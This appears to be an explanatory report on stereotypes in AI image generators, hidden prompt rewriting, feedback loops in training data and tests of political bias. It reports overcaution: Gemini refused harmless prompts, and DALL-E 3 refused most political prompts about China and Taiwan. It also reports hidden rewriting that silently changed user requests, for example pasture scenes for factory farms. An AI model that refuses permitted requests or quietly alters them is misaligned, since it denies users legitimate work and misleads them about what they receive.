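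Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often tended to hold more sexist attitudes. Using the generators might make people more sexist, people with sexist attitudes might be more drawn to the generators, or a third factor such as age might explain both. An experiment that gave people different image tools for several months and then measured their beliefs could distinguish between these explanations.

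It is also unclear whether generated portrayals change how people behave. Sim and colleagues cite Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), who found that people who saw more stereotyped image-search results for an occupation favoured men more in hiring decisions. Generated pictures may well have a similar effect, but those decisions were also made as part of a study, with no real job at stake.

### Whether an AI label helps

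The little direct evidence available doesn't support the idea that labels protect viewers by making them give less weight to AI-generated content. AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had, and the estimates didn't differ significantly between the groups. They chose sample sizes to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small one.

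In Glickman and Sharot's task with sad and happy faces, the label made the influence stronger. The researchers varied both the real source of the second answer and what participants believed the source was. The table shows how often participants switched to the second answer when it disagreed with theirs.

| Real source of the other answer | Participants thought it was an AI | Participants thought it was a person |
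|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| People | 31.8% | 11.3% |

Believing that the answer came from an AI made people two to three times as likely to adopt it, whether or not it really had. Participants may have assumed that a computer is good at averaging 12 faces seen for half a second. They might defer to an AI less on a question about the character of a nation or an ethnic group.

People may also not know when to resist an algorithm's influence. In a third task, which involved moving dots, participants reported that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the measured influence was the same.

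Most research on AI labels concerns news and measures trust in the article. The timing of the label seems to matter. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) reports preliminary results from an experiment with 997 people. A byline that named AI from the start didn't significantly change credibility, but revealing concealed AI use afterwards reduced it. Khatiwada and colleagues also revealed the AI's role late, and trust then fell by about 0.26 points out of 7. In their abstract, however, they report that disclosure improved trust, which contradicts this result. Their participants also saw the original article at the same time as the disclosure, so the disclosure may not have caused the change.

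The amount of detail in a disclosure may matter too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) tested no label, a one-line label and a detailed label on 40 readers, and concluded that only some disclosures reduce trust. About two-thirds of the readers preferred the detailed label. In a Swiss experiment, *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024), people who learned that AI had been involved became more willing to continue reading the article, perhaps out of curiosity, but not more willing to read such news in future.

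Readers can trust an article less and still absorb its picture of a country. A "Made with AI" label also doesn't show what the text left out or which group it misrepresents. A more specific warning might work better, but Gao and colleagues found that awareness of stereotypes led people to correct their choices only when they considered the stereotype harmful. A warning would therefore be least useful against flattering stereotypes, such as the charming Italian.

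### The loop through new training data

Many writers fear a feedback loop in which biased models produce biased content, which then trains the next models. People could absorb a stereotype from generated content and repeat it in their own writing and pictures, which then become training data. Developers could also collect generated content from the web and train on it directly.

Glickman and Sharot used the faces task to test one turn of the loop, from people to an AI and back to people. In the first stage, 50 people called 53% of the groups of faces "more sad", when the correct share was 50%. The researchers trained an image classifier on these judgements, and it called 65% of new groups "more sad". The classifier's answers then shifted the judgements of new participants. When people replaced the classifier in the middle stage, the bias didn't grow.

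The classifier exaggerated the bias because the judgements were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", it called every group sad. Random labels gave it nothing to learn from the faces, so its best strategy was always to give the more common answer. When the labels were accurate apart from the same slight bias toward "sad", the classifier's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

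This is good evidence that a model can enlarge a small human bias and pass it back to people. But nobody trained a second classifier on the last group's judgements, so the experiment did not test the full feedback loop. A classifier that must pick one answer also differs from an image generator, which can produce men in some pictures and women in others.

Training models on other models' output is known to make rare things disappear. Suppose 1% of a model's stories about pilots have a female pilot, and the next model learns only from 200 of these stories. There is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that none of the 200 has a female pilot. The next model then has no example to learn from, and neither does any model trained only on its stories. Real training sets are much larger, which slows this process, but models that favour typical answers speed it up.

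In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this loss in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before, and the rare parts of the original distribution, its "tails", disappeared first. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided this collapse when they kept the original human data and added the generated data to it.

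Keeping human-made data in the training set can also limit the growth of a stereotype. Suppose that human-made pictures of an occupation show 55% men, and a generator trained on them doubles the distance from an even split, to 60%. If a fifth of the next training set is generated and the rest is human-made, the data will show 56% men and the next generator 62%. Over further rounds, the generator's share of men levels off at about 63%. If half of each training set is generated, the share keeps growing until every picture shows a man.

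To show that this has happened to deployed models, researchers would need to know how much generated content the developers used and what the models would have been like without it. Audits provide much weaker evidence than that. The share of men in Stable Diffusion's pictures of workers didn't rise steadily from one version to the next, and the developers changed much more than the training data between releases.

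It isn't obvious how training on generated pictures would shift a model's portrayals of people. AlDahoul and colleagues compared a sample of faces from LAION-5B with Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of "a person". Men made up 50% of the sample and 65% of the generated pictures, while White people made up 63% of the sample and 47% of the generated pictures. Training on this generator's output would therefore tend to raise the share of men and lower the share of White people. The comparison is rough because the sample covered only high-resolution pictures with certain words in their captions.

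The lighthouse stories are better evidence that models learn from other models, because they seem to come partly from machine-written training data. But an overused name isn't a stereotype about a group. A direct test for stereotypes would be to train two copies of a model, one with generated content in its data and one without, and run the same audit on both.

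## Prompt rewriting and other attempts at correction

Retraining an image generator to change whom it draws is slow and expensive. Developers found it quicker to change the request before the generator receives it.

### How rewriting works

When ChatGPT used the image generator DALL-E 3, its language model, GPT-4, followed hidden instructions from OpenAI to rewrite a user's request as a longer prompt. DALL-E 3 received only the longer prompt. The user saw the picture but not the new prompt, although programmers who used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's interface for developers could read it. In one rewrite that Aleksandra Urman, Joachim Baumann and colleagues recorded, "a family" became five people at a picnic: an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler.

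Prompt rewriting has several purposes. A detailed prompt produces a more interesting picture than a two-word one, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) also mentions removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to describe more diverse people.

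OpenAI introduced a similar technique for DALL-E 2 in July 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says it applies to prompts such as "firefighter", which mention a person but no race or gender. An OpenAI spokesperson told New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to such prompts, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

Prompt rewriting works because generators usually follow an explicit description even when their defaults are skewed. Suppose a generator draws a man 90% of the time for "a surgeon", but draws the stated gender 98% of the time when the prompt includes one. If the rewriter adds "female" to half of the requests and "male" to the rest, women will appear in half of the pictures (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02) instead of 10%.

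It is less clear how well rewriting worked. OpenAI reported that users became 12 times as likely to say that DALL-E 2's pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but the starting figure is missing, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI scored how well different set-ups met its goals for rewritten prompts. Tuning the hidden instructions raised the score only from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step by another model raised it to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched without that step to keep the product simple and fast.

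Users soon extracted the hidden instructions. According to The Decoder's *Nach diesen Regeln generiert OpenAIs DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT eure KI-Bilder*, one rule was that people in a given occupation should not all have the same gender or race. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben, who described a December 2023 version that assigned different ancestries with equal probability. That rule was gone a month later. Users could not notice either change without extracting the instructions again.

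OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can alter the meaning of a prompt. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes the user had left empty, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

### The Gemini pictures of February 2024

In early February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot began to generate pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate results. Requests for German soldiers in 1943 returned a Black man and an Asian woman in uniform, and requests for the US Founding Fathers and for popes produced similar mixes of race and gender. Some users also reported that Gemini refused to draw white people.

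After Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained what had gone wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users all over the world ask for pictures of football players or of someone walking a dog. The tuning didn't allow for requests that clearly shouldn't show a range. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive.

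Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning affected the image model, the rewriting of prompts or both. Rewriting could easily cause this error, because a rule that adds an ancestry whenever the prompt doesn't specify one will add it to "a German soldier in 1943" as well as to "a doctor".

A developer can adjust the mix of people across thousands of pictures of doctors without making any of them false, because a doctor can look like anyone. The same adjustment made many pictures of the Founding Fathers false, because they were specific historical people.

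Google began letting users generate pictures of people again in August 2024, with a newer image model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a test for the same fault, using requests such as "The founding fathers", for which the company expects no variation in race or gender. DALL-E 3 drew the expected people 92% of the time, and GPT-4o's built-in image generator did so 97% of the time.

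### WORLDVIEW: what rewriting adds to a country

The errors in Gemini's images of soldiers were obvious, but rewriting can also add plausible details that viewers are much less likely to question. Baumann and colleagues built the WORLDVIEW benchmark to find such details. The 2026 finding that rewriting adds national stereotypes is based on this benchmark.

They started with 280 short English descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 areas of life, including housing, religion and work. These served as a baseline with no country named. They then added a place to each description and translated it into a language used there, as in "a living room in Italy" in Italian, and native speakers checked the translations. Some places, such as Switzerland, appeared in several languages, giving 31 pairings of language and place. With the baseline, each description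 had 32 versions, for a total of 8,960 prompts.

The team sent them all to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and saved the pictures and the rewritten prompts. They also planned to test xAI's system, but before they could, xAI stopped returning rewritten prompts to developers.

DALL-E 3 refused to generate images for 72% of the political prompts about China and 66% of those about Taiwan, but for under 17% of those about English-speaking places. Imagen did not refuse any of the prompts.

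The first of the study's three measures, the contextual markedness score, shows how far naming a place moves the rewritten prompt away from the baseline:

CMS = 1 − cos(e₀, e_c)

Here e₀ is the embedding of the rewritten baseline prompt, e_c is the embedding of the rewritten prompt for the place, and cos is their cosine similarity. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, in Finnish, had the highest average, at up to 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind.

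A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Finland should look different from one in Egypt. Language may also explain part of the ranking, because the American and British prompts were in English, like the baseline. But Germany ranked next, ahead of the other English-speaking places, so language can't explain all of it.

The second measure, the cultural flattening score, is about whether the rewriter adds the same few words to everything. The team listed the words that rewriting had added for each place, removed geographical names, and gave a high score to words that were common for that place and rare for the others. They then averaged two numbers:

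CFS = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of a place's added vocabulary that scores above a set threshold for distinctiveness. Spread is the share of the 280 prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic places had the highest flattening scores, up to 0.55. Only 15% to 22% of their added vocabulary was distinctive, but 77% to 96% of their prompts received at least one of the top ten words.

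The researchers wrote that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, and that averaging the two penalises an imbalance between them. An ordinary average doesn't do this. A place with a prevalence of 0.2 and a spread of 0.9 scores 0.55, the same as a place with 0.55 on both. The top scores therefore come mainly from spread. Spread is arguably the more useful measure, because a description of a Finnish ski slope should mention snow, but a description of a Finnish advertisement usually doesn't need to.

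For the third measure, the team read the 20 most distinctive words for each place and judged whether they matched familiar stereotypes. Some of the words appear below.

| Place | Words that rewriting added |
|---|---|
| Finland | snow, pine, birch, northern |
| Switzerland | alps, chalet, chocolate, fondue |
| Egypt | pyramid, sphinx, pharaonic |
| Mexico | sombrero, mariachi, cactus, tacos |
| Saudi Arabia | desert, palm, thobe |
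| United States | suburban, porch, lawn, baseball |

The rewritten prompts are better evidence than the word lists, which don't prove much alone because any method that looks for distinctive words will find some for every country. For "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3's rewriter placed the politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground.

### Separating the rewriter from the image model

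A koala in the finished picture could come from the rewritten prompt or from the image model, which may also associate Australia with koalas. To separate the two, Baumann and colleagues used two open image models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2. They gave each model the original prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and then GPT-Image's rewrites of them, keeping all other settings the same. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the team analysed the descriptions in the same way as the prompts.

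With the rewritten prompts, the average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux. These scores are much higher than those for the prompts, perhaps because it is easier for a word to be distinctive among four countries than among 31. The rise was largest for the United Kingdom. Words that became distinctive only after rewriting included "outback" and "kangaroo" for Australia, "cobblestone" and "pub" for the UK, and "marigold" and "taj" for India.

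The same model generated both sets of pictures, so the rewritten text must have caused the difference. The image models also contribute stereotypes. For India, they produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and rewriting the prompts added other clichés.

Any long description will make a picture more specific than a short one, so part of the effect may come from the added detail itself. The team could have tested this with a second rewriter told to add equally detailed but culturally neutral text. GPT-Image lets developers choose the rewriting model, and the team chose a very small one, GPT-5.4 nano, partly to save money. A larger model might write less stereotyped prompts.

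Most of the 31 pairings involve languages other than English, so the team added a smaller test on Switzerland. They compared pictures from German, French or Italian prompts with pictures from English prompts, and then with pictures from rewritten English prompts. Changing the language mostly changed details such as billboards and stovetops, while rewriting introduced fondue and lederhosen, although lederhosen are better known as Bavarian and Austrian dress. In this one case, rewriting also had its own effect outside the English-speaking countries.

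### Farms with every cow on grass

Rewriting can also misrepresent subjects unrelated to nationality. *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) drew attention to a February 2025 study of farm pictures. The study covers only DALL-E 3, which ChatGPT no longer uses by default.

For *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025) generated 4,800 pictures of dairy and pig farms, 100 for each of 48 prompts. Some prompts were plain ("A dairy farm"), while others asked for a "typical" farm or a picture that "accurately represents the reality" of most farms. Half of the prompts also included a sentence that OpenAI suggests to limit prompt rewriting. GPT-4o sorted the pictures into indoor and outdoor scenes, and Sheng checked every one.

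The table shows the results for prompts that named no country.

| Request | Cows outdoors, normal rewriting | Cows indoors, rewriting blocked | Pigs outdoors, normal rewriting | Pigs indoors, rewriting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 60% | 99% | 96% |
| "Typical" | 100% | 56% | 99% | 82% |
| "Reality" | 94% | not possible | 91% | not possible |

The sentence did not stop the rewriting of the "reality" prompts. *Guest speaker Sky Sheng*, a summary of a talk about the research, quotes the rewritten version of a prompt that had asked for what most dairy farms look like. The new version described a wide field with Holstein cows on lush grass and a large red barn.

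When prompts named a country, at least 90% of the dairy pictures for every country showed pasture after rewriting. Without rewriting, the prompt for the United States gave pasture in 4% of pictures, close to the figure of under 3% of milking cows in farm statistics. The prompt for New Zealand gave pasture in 29%, although about 99% of cows there have access to it. Rewriting therefore made the American pictures far less accurate and the New Zealand ones more accurate.

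Sheng and colleagues say the rewritten prompts convey disinformation, which they define as deliberately spreading falsehoods, but their study doesn't show that OpenAI intended to hide indoor farming. A rewriter instructed to make pictures attractive might add sunshine and grass without any rule about livestock. The researchers say they can only speculate about why the prompts are rewritten this way, because OpenAI hasn't published the full instructions.

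### Instructions, data and retraining

Developers can also give instructions to language models, but in StereoTales, directly telling models not to rely on stereotypes left most of the associations in place. Instructions are easy to add and reverse, but they don't change the model itself. For this reason, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), calls prompt changes a superficial patch.

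Developers can also try to correct bias earlier, by rebalancing the training data. When OpenAI filtered sexual and violent images out of DALL-E 2's training data, the filter removed a larger share of images of women than of men. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, models trained on the filtered data sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women than models trained on the original data.

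To correct this, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filter had made scarcer. In a simplified version, if a filter removes 14% of the pictures of women and 6% of those of men, each remaining picture of a woman counts 1/0.86 = 1.16 times, and each remaining picture of a man 1/0.94 = 1.06 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports that reweighting reduced shifts of 14% and 6% in the frequency of words such as "woman" and "man" to about 1% and −1%. For those words, this roughly restored the balance of the original web data, but it did not correct any bias already in that data.

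For DALL-E 3, OpenAI replaced some broad filters for sexual content with narrower ones, partly because the broad ones had removed many pictures of women.

Even well-balanced training data may not be enough to prevent bias, because generators can amplify patterns in it. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which women made up 25% of the training pictures for "engineer" but only about 10% of the generated ones.

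Retraining can change a model's associations directly. Training a large generator from scratch is usually too expensive, so researchers more often adjust a small set of added weights and penalise the model when its pictures move away from a chosen mixture. Fine-tuning has also brought the variety of language models' output close to that of people. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 gives an idea of how much image products can change from one model to the next. It used prompts for one person, such as "a doctor", and repeated each prompt 20 times.

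| Result for single people | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people | 7% | 2% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

The people in GPT-4o's pictures were much more racially varied than those in DALL-E 3's, although East Asian people were rarer. Gender changed less, and for 54% of the prompts, all 20 of GPT-4o's pictures still showed the same gender. It isn't possible to tell from this comparison which correction was responsible, because GPT-4o generates pictures by a different method from DALL-E 3 and OpenAI changed the training as well.

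It is also unclear whether the gains lasted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a more recent generator, reports tests for violence, hate, sexual content and political material, but none for who appears when a prompt doesn't specify. The product still expands short requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes turning a basic prompt into a "well-researched and thought-through final image" as a feature of the thinking mode.

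### What the pictures should match

All of these methods need a target, and developers and auditors disagree about what it should be. Smith and colleagues found that automated audits often use equal shares as the target, in their view without good justification. They also found that few studies specify how close to the target a result must be. One study they cite, by Naik and Nushi, set a margin of 5% and found that only 8 of the 43 occupations it tested were that close to US workforce statistics.

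A good argument for equal shares is that a request for "a surgeon" doesn't specify a country, so there is no particular workforce to copy. Workforce figures also reflect past exclusion, and a picture can show who is able to do a job without representing who does it now. The target is fairly simple for gender, at least if the auditor counts only men and women, but for race it depends on the list of categories. OpenAI's test uses seven, so equal shares would give each about 14%. Splitting "White" into two categories would lower every share to 12.5%, and people previously counted as White would make up a quarter of the pictures.

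Labour statistics avoid that arbitrariness because auditors can check them. They also suit users who want to know what the world is like. If 90% of the workers in an occupation are men, a textbook that shows equal numbers of men and women could lead students to think women face no barriers there. But the developer still has to choose a country and a year, and most audits use US data.

The case for accuracy is strongest for images of the past, since a picture of the Founding Fathers shows particular people whose appearance is known. But it is hard to decide which requests are like this. A developer who assumes that people in any historical scene looked alike could erase real variety, for example in a Roman port or among the soldiers of the British Empire.

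The argument for following the user's request is that the picture belongs to the user's project. In a study summarised by Microsoft Research and described by Popular AI, 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images, and automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, one developer mainly wanted OpenAI to publish what the rewriter does, so that customers could decide whether to use it. The argument is little help when the user has no preference, because the generator must still draw somebody.

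These targets suit different requests, so they conflict less than the debate suggests. A user's stated preference should come first, and OpenAI's policy is to follow it even when the result is historically inaccurate. If the prompt names a real group of people, the picture should match them. For open requests, the choice between equal shares and statistics is a disagreement about values. OpenAI says its data don't imply a single "correct" balance, though it eventually wants pictures from open prompts to reflect the user's location. Showing users the rewritten prompt would let them see which choice was made, and would also have revealed the red barn. If they could also edit it, they could change that choice, though this wouldn't settle the disagreement.

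### Political slant and US federal rules

Developers also have to choose a target when they test chatbots for political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. A language model scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics, so the second figure is a poor measure of how often its political answers are biased.

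Anthropic's November 2025 test of political even-handedness uses 1,350 counterfactual pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing political positions, such as asking for an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing arguments and whether the chatbot refused. For even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

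Comparing paired answers can reveal unequal effort that a single answer would not, such as three careful paragraphs for one side and one for the other. But the comparison measures equal treatment rather than accuracy. If the evidence clearly favours one side, two equally persuasive essays can score perfectly and still mislead readers about that evidence. OpenAI's test has a related problem, because its judge must decide what counts as fair coverage of a topic.

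The US government has also set a standard for the language models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its opening section criticizes an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, an evident reference to Gemini. Under the order, agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

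In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that told agencies to put these principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The requirements cover only federal purchases, but a company that sells the same model to the public may prefer to tune it only once.

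The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology. But removing an instruction to diversify wouldn't make a system neutral, because the defaults from its training data would remain. The exception for judgements that users can readily see may matter more in practice, since it gives vendors a reason to disclose their hidden instructions.
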